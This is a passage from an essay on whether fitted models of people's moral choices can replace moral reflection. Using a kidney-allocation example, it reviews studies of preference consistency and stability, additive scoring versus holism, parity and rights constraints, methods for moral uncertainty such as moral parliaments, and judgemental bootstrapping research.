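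This argument rules out reasoning that checks each answer against the earlier ones, but someone can pass the test without remembering those answers. A participant who consciously decides to spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers looks only at the current scenario, yet her choices never contradict each other, except through rounding to whole millions. The average participant instead saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but a simple conscious rule could produce that pattern too. Intuition is still a likely explanation for many of the answers, since a session took only about 15 minutes, but the results don't exclude deliberation.

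If the researchers are right, though, their result supports the substitution view. A model fitted to these judgements could leave out reflection without losing anything, because the participants didn't reflect either. But Guzmán and colleagues also accept that arguments and reflection can change how a person sees a dilemma, and so change the weights.

Consistency also has little to do with being correct. Each of 367 participants gave the same extreme answer in all 42 scenarios, either sacrificing as many civilians as it took to save the soldiers or sacrificing none, so all of them were perfectly consistent. But the two groups disagree about whether to kill millions of people. Unless both answers are morally acceptable, at least one group is wrong, and the consistency test can't show which.

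The fitted weights also depended on the story. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians' and soldiers' lives count equally, the average weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds a ranking for the situation at hand and then discards it. If a hospital measures how much waiting time counts among patients who did everything their doctors asked, the result may not hold for patients who refused an earlier kidney.

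### Asking the same question again

The war study tested whether people's answers were consistent with one another within one sitting, while Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people would give the same answers on different days. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people answered at least 300 questions each, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in varying order and layout to make them harder to recognise.

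In three of the pairs, one patient had a much stronger case, and people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. In the other three, where participants disagreed with one another, people departed from their own usual choice between 12% and 14% of the time. In one of these pairs, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. Someone choosing by coin toss would depart from their more frequent choice at most about half the time, so 14% is more than a quarter of the rate expected from chance.

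Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants answered the same pair differently. They could go back after each choice, but on the repeated pairs they did so less than 2% of the time. On the hard pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They were also less consistent when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. The researchers point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days without changing her mind. But the choice still matters to the patients, so a hospital that knew its surgeon was indifferent would do better to hold an open lottery than to let the result depend on the day she chose.

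The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than models of different people, which agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from the fitting, since even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

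This instability is worst where a modeller most needs reliable answers. To find out whether someone's weight on dependants is 0.9 or 1.1, a researcher has to ask about patients whose scores are nearly equal, because a patient who is far ahead would be chosen under either weight. Active learning, a technique that picks the most informative question to ask next, may therefore select the questions on which people waver. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the technique's success depends on how much people's answers vary and on what the modeller assumes about their preferences.

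*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with several of the same researchers. It analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when some differences between the patients favoured one and some favoured the other. Models trained on one person's answers made more mistakes for the people who changed their answers most. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and its error rate tended to rise as more time passed after training.

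Moral surveys may still be useful despite these findings. If a hospital wants to know whether people would give a kidney to someone who gains 20 years over someone similar who gains 10, asking once is probably enough. A one-point lead for B is less reliable, because the weights behind it might have been different if people had been asked on another day. Both studies also asked members of the public about hypothetical cases, and doctors who make such decisions for a living may answer more consistently.

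### Preferences that the question helps to create

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists have argued that a person asked an unfamiliar question often has no existing preference to report. She may hold firm general values, such as that children matter and that queues should be fair, without having decided how many years of waiting equal one child. When a researcher asks, she puts together an answer on the spot, and the question's wording and format affect it.

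Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a well-known example in the early 1970s. Many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but set a higher price on the second. Choosing drew their attention to the chance of winning, while pricing drew it to the size of the prize. If the same thing happens with kidneys, swing weighting might put a surgeon's weight on dependants at 1.5 while her choices imply 0.8. The researcher couldn't then find her real weight by checking which method was more accurate, because the surgeon may not have had one before the questions began.

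Asking people for their reasons can also change their answers. Keswani and colleagues report that two of the 20 participants in the kidney patient interviews described earlier changed their minds about whether dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them why. If people construct their preferences as they answer, this needn't be a fault in the interview, because the participants may have been thinking the question through for the first time.

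Such changes are hard to interpret. In the larger study of repeated choices, many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have grown tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, in which case a model should copy their early answers. But the later answers would be the ones to copy if participants were still working out what they thought during the study, which may also have happened. The choices would look the same either way, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

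If asking helps to create the weight, whoever designs the questions has some influence over the result and must decide how much information, time and argument people should have before their answers count. A defender of the substitution view can accept this and say that the hospital should ask once, under good conditions, and then store the weights. This is reasonable, but deciding which conditions are good already takes moral reflection. The claim that asking helps to create the weight also has limits. People gave the same answer to the easy pairs 99% of the time, so they were hardly forming new values at each session.

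### Answers with nothing at stake

These answers were hypothetical and did not affect who received a kidney. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people choose in a survey and what they choose when the choice has real consequences, and it may be larger for moral questions. *Do we say what we do?* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter that found the bias for a moral public good but not for a morally neutral private one. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter thought people overstated what they would pay for moral goods because they wanted to see themselves in a good light.

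Smeele and colleagues tested a common remedy called cheap talk, in which the researcher explains hypothetical bias before the questions begin and urges people to choose as if they really had to pay. The 651 Dutch participants chose between policies for making more donor organs usable. The policies differed in the number of deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life after a transplant and the monthly rise in everyone's health insurance premium. About a third of the participants read no warning, about a third read the warning, and the rest read it and answered a short follow-up question about it.

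People who read no warning were willing to pay €3.72 a month for every 100 deaths avoided. The warning, which was only a few sentences long, reduced this measure of the weight on saving lives by €0.93 (25%), or by €1.33 (36%) with the follow-up question. People would pay about €21 a month to improve patients' quality of life from moderate to good, and the warning hardly changed this amount.

The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The study had no real payments to compare with the answers, and the researchers accept that the warning may have pushed people towards thinking about costs. Even a perfect match with real payments wouldn't settle the moral question. If someone says that a stranger's life is worth €4 a month to her and then pays €2, her answer predicted her behaviour poorly, but it may have been the better judgement of what she ought to pay. Calling the difference a bias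 in her answer assumes that her behaviour is the correct standard.

### Refusing the comparison

Some people object to being asked how much one value counts against another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, partly with the anthropologist Alan Fiske, studied what he called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a human life, against a secular one, such as money. In a 2000 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. The longer he thought about it, the worse they judged him, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. People evidently don't object to hard choices as such, since they approved of his deliberating over which boy to save.

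A standard choice experiment can't record a refusal, because participants have to pick an option. Smeele and colleagues add a penalty to a policy's score if it has lower premiums than the alternative but leads to more deaths or worse health. The model can then estimate how much people would pay to avoid such a trade-off. But this assigns a monetary value even to a refusal to put a monetary value on lives. Someone who finds the trade-off distasteful and someone who thinks it forbidden may make the same ten choices, and Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that models of this type may obscure the difference between a strong preference and a principled refusal.

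Among people who read no warning, religious participants would pay €3.79 a month to avoid a taboo trade-off, while the figure for non-religious participants was minus €2.90, so they slightly favoured policies that involved one. After the warning, the figure for religious participants fell close to zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning made religious people consider costs and left the others largely unaffected. However, their published estimates imply that the figure for non-religious participants rose to between €1 and €2, a shift of more than €4. These estimates are imprecise, but they don't fit well with the idea that the warning simply corrected an exaggeration by religious people.

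There is a good case that refusing to compare lives with money is a mistake. A health service has a limited budget, so its spending decisions put an implicit price on life. If it spends €500,000 to save one life and turns down another programme that would save lives for €50,000 each, it could have saved ten people with the same money. Someone who refuses to make the comparison may be putting her self-image ahead of patients she will never meet.

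But refusal can also express a judgement about what kind of reason money is. If a hospital let a patient buy a place at the top of the waiting list, it could use the payment to save other patients. Many people who understood this would still object. They may think that selling the place wrongs the others on the list, and that a higher price wouldn't make it any better. One interviewed participant took a similar position in a case that didn't involve money, declining to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's.

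One way to find out which it is would be to tell the person the consequences of her refusal and ask her again. If she changes her mind on learning that patients will die because of it, she probably hadn't thought about them before. If she still refuses and can explain why the comparison would wrong someone, the hospital has an argument to answer. It could rule out certain exchanges before it scores any patients, or it could conclude that she is mistaken and overrule her. But entering a very large number in the weights column would misreport her view.

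## Combining the considerations into a verdict

Once the hospital has its list and its weights, it still needs a way to get from them to a decision. The kidney rule does this by adding. If a patient *x* has the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ of the considerations, and the weights are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the kidney goes to whoever scores highest. Adding looks like the neutral part of the model, but it involves two moral assumptions. One is that a consideration makes the same difference in every context, so that another year of waiting is worth one point to any patient, whatever else is true of her. The other is that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of any other. Under the hospital's rule, a patient who would gain a single year of life but has waited 16 years has exactly as strong a claim as A, who would gain 15 and has waited 2.

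Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a precise version of the first assumption. They represent a moral theory by the properties that matter in each context and a relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. They call a theory atomistic if adding the same properties to both sides of a comparison never changes the result, and holistic if it sometimes does. For example, if an atomistic theory says that five more years of life outweigh three more years of waiting when neither patient has children, it must say the same when both do. Additive rules are always atomistic because the points for shared properties cancel out.

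### A wait that counts for nothing

Suppose B's file shows that the hospital offered B a suitable kidney after two years, and that B declined it and several others since. The committee therefore decides not to count the last three years of waiting. B's score drops from 18 to 15, which puts A ahead by 2 points. B has still waited five years, and the committee still gives waiting the same weight for everyone else. Those three years would normally strengthen B's claim, but here they don't because B declined the kidneys.

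If B instead declined the kidneys so that sicker patients could have them, some people would think B's wait deserves extra credit. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this the holism of reasons, meaning that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Dietrich and List quote his example of breaking the law. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

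Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the same assumption in philosophers' arguments. To test whether a factor matters, philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In an example by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, while another, with the same motive, lets his cousin drown after an accident. The two men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Kagan replied that this follows only if a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other. If factors sometimes multiply instead of adding, a factor that matters a great deal elsewhere can make no difference in a particular pair.

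A hospital committee could easily make this mistake if it compared two patients who had both declined suitable kidneys and differed only in how long they had waited. It might see no reason to prefer either patient and conclude that waiting never counts. Swing weighting carries a similar risk, because the hospital takes the surgeon's answers about a patient at the bottom of every range and applies them to patients who are far from the bottom.

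### Writing the exceptions into the rule

The usual repair is an interaction term, which lets one consideration alter the effect of another:

score(x) = years of life + years waited + 1.5 × dependants − declined × years waited since first refusal

Here *declined* is 1 for a patient who has turned down a suitable kidney and 0 for anyone else. B scores 10 + 5 + 3 − 3 = 15. A modeller can write a term like this for any combination of considerations, but ten considerations have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The modeller can't realistically estimate all of these terms from a survey, and so has to choose which ones to include.

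Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults*, offers a repair that relies on logic instead of arithmetic. A default is a rule that holds normally but allows exceptions. For the kidney, the defaults might include these:

- A longer wait favours a patient.
- If the wait is longer because the patient declined suitable kidneys, disregard it.
- If she declined them to help sicker patients, count it after all.

When defaults conflict, a priority ordering determines which prevails, and on Horty's account people reach that ordering by reasoning from further defaults. His account also covers exclusionary reasons, which Raz described. For example, B's refusals remove the long wait from consideration rather than outweighing it. Horty uses the account to examine Dancy's argument from holism, the view that reasons vary with context, to the conclusion that morality doesn't depend on general principles. In the list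 above, the force of waiting varies according to general rules, so holism alone doesn't show that a model is impossible.

The logic derives conclusions from the defaults, but it can't supply the defaults. The second default required the committee to decide that it is unfair to gain priority by refusing kidneys, and the third required somebody to think of a patient who refuses out of generosity.

A modeller can also keep the additive rule and change the columns. If "years waited" becomes "years waited without a suitable offer", B has two years, and plain addition gives the kidney to A. Dietrich and List show that such redescription can turn any holistic theory that fits their framework into an atomistic one, if the modeller may use any property. But unlimited redescription can also reproduce any set of verdicts. With a column for "being patient B on this list today", the hospital could justify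 giving the kidney to B whatever else was in the file. Dietrich and List regard such representations as unilluminating, and say that the modeller must first take a view on which properties could be morally relevant.

Statistics can't replace moral judgment in that decision, although a defender of the substitution view might argue otherwise. Researchers could fit many models to people's choices and keep the simplest one that predicts new choices well, without reflecting on whether people should choose that way. If people discount a wait that follows a refusal, and also discount the wait of patients with foreign names, the chosen model would include a term for each, because both improve the predictions. Someone still has to judge that the first is a fair exception and the second a prejudice.

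How many exceptions a model needs depends on how far holism goes. Particularists such as Dancy, who deny that moral judgement depends on principles, have often held that almost anything could be a reason in a suitable context. Years of life would then be no more a reason by default than the colour of a patient's shoelaces. Some particularists reply that certain features are reasons by default and lose their force only when something interferes. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to stop the "flattening" of the moral landscape. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weaker particularism, on which some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This would suit a modeller better, because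 the hospital could fix the direction of some columns and write exceptions only for the rest. It would still have to decide which columns to fix, and even years of life might not qualify, since a patient may not want to live longer.

### Patients who cannot be ranked

An additive rule gives every patient a number, so for any two patients either one scores higher or they tie. Some comparisons don't seem to fit any of these possibilities. If the hospital lowers the weight on dependants to 1, A and B tie at 17. If the doctors then learn that A would live one month longer than they first thought, the rule gives A the kidney. But a surgeon who had found the two claims too different to rank probably wouldn't think an extra month settled the matter. If she had thought the claims exactly equal, any improvement should have settled it. So in her view the claims are not equal, and neither is stronger.

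This is the Small-Improvement Argument, which Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, applies to comparisons such as a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Many philosophers would conclude that the options are incomparable, perhaps because the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement. Chang disagrees, and uses the Chaining Argument to show that such options can be compared. B clearly has a stronger claim than a patient just like A who would gain only one year of life, so those two are comparable. This patient's life expectancy can then be raised one month at a time until it reaches A's 15 years. If one extra month can never turn comparable patients into incomparable ones, A and B must be comparable as well. Since neither has the stronger claim and the claims aren't equal, Chang concludes that there is a fourth possibility, that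 they are "on a par".

The reasoning resembles an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn the heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way and that the Chaining Argument relies on this vagueness. Chang replies that hard cases are not merely vague. People can settle whether a borderline bald man counts as bald by stipulating that he does, but if a committee stipulates that A's claim is stronger, its members can still sensibly wonder whether it is. That does seem true of the kidney. It supports the view that hard cases involve more than vagueness, but gives less support to the specific claim that there is a fourth relation.

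The formal repair is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that a theory on which some values are incomparable would naturally produce one. The hospital could build one by accepting every weight on dependants between 0.5 and 2, and ranking one patient above another only if she scores higher at every weight in that range. B's lead over A is twice the weight on dependants, minus 2, so it ranges from −1 to +2 and the patients are unranked. Another month of life for A would shift this range only slightly, leaving them unranked. A's twin, who would gain 16 years, still ranks above A at every weight.

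This reproduces the surgeon's reaction but may not capture parity, because an unranked pair might be on a par or incomparable, and the ordering doesn't distinguish the two. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving each option a range of values instead of a single number can't represent parity either.

The hospital also has to decide what to do with an unranked pair. Dietrich and List describe three methods for choosing from an incomplete ranking, and these methods lead to different decisions here.

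| Rule for what is permissible | A and B on the list | A, A's twin and B on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a patient who ranks at least level with everyone | Nobody | Nobody |
| Choose a patient whom nobody outranks | A or B | Twin or B |
| Choose whoever ranks at least level with the most patients | A or B | Twin |

Under the strictest rule, the hospital does wrong whatever it chooses. Under the last rule, the twin gets the kidney ahead of B only because A is also on the list and the twin outranks A, even though nobody would choose A over the twin. All three rules are well defined. To choose among them, the committee must decide whether a pair it can't rank presents a moral dilemma, a free choice or something else. Setting the range of weights is also a moral choice. If the committee thought any weight below 1.1 unreasonable, B would rank above A, and there would be no hard case.

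### Losses that nothing makes up for

In a well-known example, a healthy visitor comes to the hospital, and his organs could save several patients who will otherwise die. Suppose each patient would gain 20 years and the visitor would lose 40. With five patients, killing him gains 60 years overall. If the hospital adds a penalty for killing equal to 100 years, the total falls to −40 and he is safe. With eight patients, the total is 160 − 40 − 100 = 20, which favors killing him. A larger penalty would only raise the number of patients it takes. Most people think the visitor has a right not to be killed, and that this right isn't just a very large penalty.

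The fix is to limit which considerations are added together. A constraint removes every option that violates a right before the remaining options are scored. Lexical priority means comparing options on the most important consideration first and using the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains in his theory of justice.

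Absolute priority is too strong for most considerations. If years of life had absolute priority over waiting time, a patient who would gain one extra day would go ahead of someone who had waited ten years longer. Absolute priority is a problem even for rights, when there is a small risk of violating them. Consent forms sometimes get mixed up, so any transplant programme runs some risk of taking an organ without consent. If avoiding that risk had absolute priority, the hospital would have to close the programme.

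"Rights come first" can also be interpreted in several ways. Dietrich and List discuss Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who comes upon an army captain about to kill ten innocent people. The captain offers to spare the others if Jim kills one. If the aim is to minimise rights violations, which Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", Jim should accept. If the theory forbids Jim himself to kill, he should decline, and the captain will kill all ten. On a still stricter theory, no option that violates a right is permissible, so someone whose every option violates one can't act rightly. A modeller can write down each of these theories in a line or two, but people have argued for decades about whether Jim should kill.

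Many people who accept constraints also think it is permissible to break them when enough is at stake, for instance if killing one person would save a million. A model can include a threshold *t*, so that killing is forbidden if it saves fewer than *t* people and allowed otherwise. But it is hard to see why one more life should make that difference, or how anyone would discover the right value of *t*.

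Compensation can fail even where nobody's rights are involved. Dietrich and List take an example from Alex Voorhoeve, inspired by the work of Larry Temkin, with three options:

| Option | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

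Many people would choose the second option over the first and the third over the second, because the total welfare is higher. But they would choose the first over the third, because letting someone die to spare others a trivial problem seems disrespectful to the person who dies. These choices form a circle, so no fixed score for each option can reproduce them. Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful, which an option has if someone would lose very much more from it than anybody would lose from some available alternative. They rank every option without this property above every option with it, and otherwise rank options by total welfare. This gives all three of the choices people would make, and the ranking of the sets of properties contains no circle.

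With all three options available, the repaired model selects treating the considerable impairment. If the terminally ill person, who was not going to be treated anyway, then drops out, the model selects treating the very slight impairment instead. This may be correct, because letting a person die for the sake of trivial benefits could be wrong in a way that stops mattering once nobody is dying. But someone still has to think about whether it is correct and how much counts as "very much more", which Dietrich and List stipulate for the example.

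However, constraints partly support the substitution view. Once the hospital has adopted a rule against killing visitors, having its surgeons reconsider the rule in each case would hardly make patients safer and could defeat the rule's purpose.

### Adding up whole moral theories

Someone who can't decide which of these repairs is right could try to avoid the decision by using several models at once, each in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be correct. MacAskill and colleagues defend a method of this kind for moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. The decision-maker gives each moral theory *T* a credence, P(T), which is her degree of belief in it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is then

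EC(A) = P(T₁) × (choiceworthiness of A on T₁) + … + P(Tₙ) × (choiceworthiness of A on Tₙ)

By default, she should choose the option with the highest total. This is the additive rule applied to theories instead of considerations, with credences as the weights.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has 40% credence in an impartial theory, on which she should give the money to Malaria Consortium, an effective charity, and 60% credence in a theory that gives priority to close relatives.

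| | Impartial theory (40%) | Family theory (60%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The method favors the charity by a wide margin, even though she thinks the family theory is more likely to be true. Makins sees this sensitivity to the stakes as an advantage. People wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash, and someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine might still avoid it in case it is seriously wrong.

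The result depends on how the two theories' numbers are scaled relative to each other. Dividing both of the impartial theory's numbers by 100 changes nothing within that theory, because the charity is still far better than the family by the same proportion. But the totals become 28 for the charity and about 36 for the family, so the family gets the money. Neither theory includes an exchange rate between its own units and the other's, so the calculation can't show which version to use. Makins adds that choiceworthiness may not even mean the same thing in different theories, and that some theories have no numbers to convert. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid coveting a neighbour's wife but don't assign a number to it.

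On the original scale, the charity wins if the lottery winner's credence in the impartial theory is above a threshold of a little under 2%. Makins calls this problem "swamping". A theory that the lottery winner thinks is almost certainly false can determine what she does if it makes the differences between her options large enough. Wearing a seatbelt is sensible for the same reason, because high stakes can outweigh a low probability. Any method that removes swamping completely will therefore also ignore some high stakes.

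Variance voting, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss for theories whose scales can't be compared, is one way to set the exchange rate. It rescales the theories so that their scores have the same spread. If the rescaling uses only these two options, the gap between them is the same under both theories, and the family wins because it has 60% of the credence. If it uses more options, the gaps can differ again. So to use this method, the lottery winner has to choose which options to include and believe that giving theories an equal spread treats them fairly.

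Makins suggests taking the numbers from the person making the decision instead. The person asks how much she would desire an option if a given theory were true, and uses her answer in place of that theory's own value. The numbers then share a scale because they all measure her desires. But she has to supply each of them, and she may weigh her own interests against morality when she does. If she would rather help her family even if the impartial theory were true, her family will get the money. Makins's method may be a good account of what is rational for her to do, but it doesn't settle what she owes to strangers.

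### Moral parliaments

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed a method that avoids an exchange rate between moral theories. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. To stop the largest group from winning every vote, the delegates negotiate as if each group's chance of winning equalled its share of the seats.

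Suppose a hospital director has 60% credence that kidneys should go to whoever would gain the most years of life, and 40% that they should go to whoever has waited longest. She has two kidneys to allocate. For the first, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B has waited three years longer. For the second, D would gain one more year than E, but E has waited eight years longer. The "years of life" delegates offer a deal in which A gets the first kidney and E gets the second.

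| | Expected gain without a deal | Gain with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Years-of-life delegates | 0.6 × (5 + 1) = 3.6 years of life | 5 years of life |
| Waiting-time delegates | 0.4 × (3 + 8) = 4.4 years of waiting | 8 years of waiting |

Both groups do better by their own standards, and nobody has to convert years of life into years of waiting. A majority vote would have given both kidneys to the patients who would live longest. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a related idea, in which each theory controls a share of the person's resources. The lottery winner could give 40% of the money to the charity and 60% to her family. A hospital could similarly divide a year's supply of kidneys, though not a single kidney.

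The director has to choose which decisions the delegates consider together, and these deals depend on her choice. If she had decided about A and B on different days, there would have been nothing to trade. Delegates for a theory with an absolute constraint would bargain poorly, since they would give up everything else to avoid a single violation. The director also decides which theories get seats. If she has 1% credence in a view she considers racist, she has to decide whether its delegates may trade for anything.

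One suggestion is that moral parliaments are for people who remain undecided after considering all the arguments. This fits the tool view. The director reflects first, then uses the parliament to reach a decision despite her remaining doubt, because she must allocate the kidneys before they become unusable. But it is harder to tell when she has considered all the arguments. A 60–40 split in her credences looks the same whether she reached it after ten years of thought or ten minutes, and because the parliament gives an answer either way, it makes it easier to stop after ten minutes. If she later hears a good argument for the waiting list, she has to change the number of seats herself, because the bargaining starts from whatever credences she gives it.

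## When a model's verdicts are better than a person's

A surgeon can choose sensible weights for the kidney rule and still apply them badly. She may be tired, or read one file more carefully than the other. A model fitted to her past choices would apply her weights the same way every time. If her lapses do more harm than whatever the model leaves out, the hospital would do better to follow the model than to ask her. Psychologists call this use of a model judgemental bootstrapping. It is the best case for the substitution view, because it starts from the judgement of the person it replaces and has a good record in clinical work.

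### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed a study in which 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between these ratings and the diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had already made. A correlation of 0 means the ratings are no guide to the diagnoses, and 1 means they match perfectly.

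For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best predicted that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The models' average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

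The margin was small, and Goldberg's equations show where it came from:

accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well such a sum can predict the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. C measures whether the judge tends to be right when she departs from the model of her ratings, as she would if she recognised patterns that a weighted sum can't express.

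For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's is about 0.24 + 0.05, or 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. So departing from the weighted sum lowered her accuracy by 0.07, and her sense of the patterns raised it by about 0.05. A psychologist with a somewhat better sense of the patterns would have been more accurate than her model.

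Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The averages correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model fitted to them did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels many individual lapses while keeping any insight the psychologists share. Goldberg considered it very inefficient, because every psychologist has to rate every patient, but a hospital with few kidneys to allocate might be able to manage it.

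### Does it matter which weights?

Bootstrapping seems to work by extracting what a person knows about how much each item should count from her inconsistent judgments. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing models of judges with models that used random weights. The random weights kept only the direction of each item, so higher test scores, for example, still counted in a student's favour. He also tried giving every item the same weight. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

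| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by a student's teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that researchers assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

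Equal weights did best every time. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which factors matter and whether each counts for or against, but bad at combining them. If so, the expert mainly contributes the list of considerations. Dawes accepted that a linear model can't draw up that list for her.

A hospital that took this advice would still have to decide what equal weighting means. If each year of life, year of waiting and dependant counts for one point, patients A and B tie at 17. Dawes warned against adding quantities in different units without first putting them on a common scale. If the hospital divides each amount by the range it used for swing weighting, A scores 0.75 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.95 and B scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so B wins. A researcher predicting grades or diagnoses could test which scaling predicts better, but the hospital has no comparable outcome to check its choice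 against when it allocates the kidney.

### How far the finding extends

Later reviews support bootstrapping, though they offer less support for replacing an expert. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. The tasks ranged from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07.

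The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth found the same pattern across about 250 task environments, with gains of 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. They suggest that experts take account of things that a linear model of their judgements can't capture. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann used a smaller set of tasks and corrected for measurement error, experts gained slightly more than novices, so the evidence is unsettled.

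The gain was 0.08 where accuracy was measured against an objective standard, such as whether a firm went bankrupt, and 0.03 where it was measured against another person's judgement, such as a doctor's opinion of how severe a case was. This comparison is the most relevant result for moral questions, but the second figure comes from only four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.19 to 0.25, is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss. An expert's opinion is also a much less disputed standard than any available for deciding who ought to get a kidney.

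### Evidence that reflection is unreliable

Bootstrapping addresses lapses in how a person applies their moral view. A defender of substitution can add that the reflection behind that view is also unreliable, even among people who do it for a living.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral scenarios in varying order. The order affected all three groups' judgements to a similar degree, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. This is a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, because if a philosopher's principles depend on which case she read first, using them to correct her judgements may only make her first reaction look systematic.

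In their next study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether more thought would make philosophers less susceptible to the order and wording of moral problems. They used trolley problems and a well-known puzzle about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. People choose the certain option more often when they read that "200 will be saved" than when they read that "400 will die", though the two descriptions are equivalent. The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as other academics. They were no less susceptible when they had to pause and consider other versions of the case, or when they knew the problem, claimed expertise or already had a stable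 opinion.

According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed the order effects. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists for five known biases and found that some of the biases affected them, though the experts did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. None of this research tests reflection at its best, because the participants think briefly about a puzzle, alone and with nothing at stake, while a committee may argue for weeks about a policy. But a surgeon with a kidney on ice also has little time to decide, and so is closer to the participants than to the committee.

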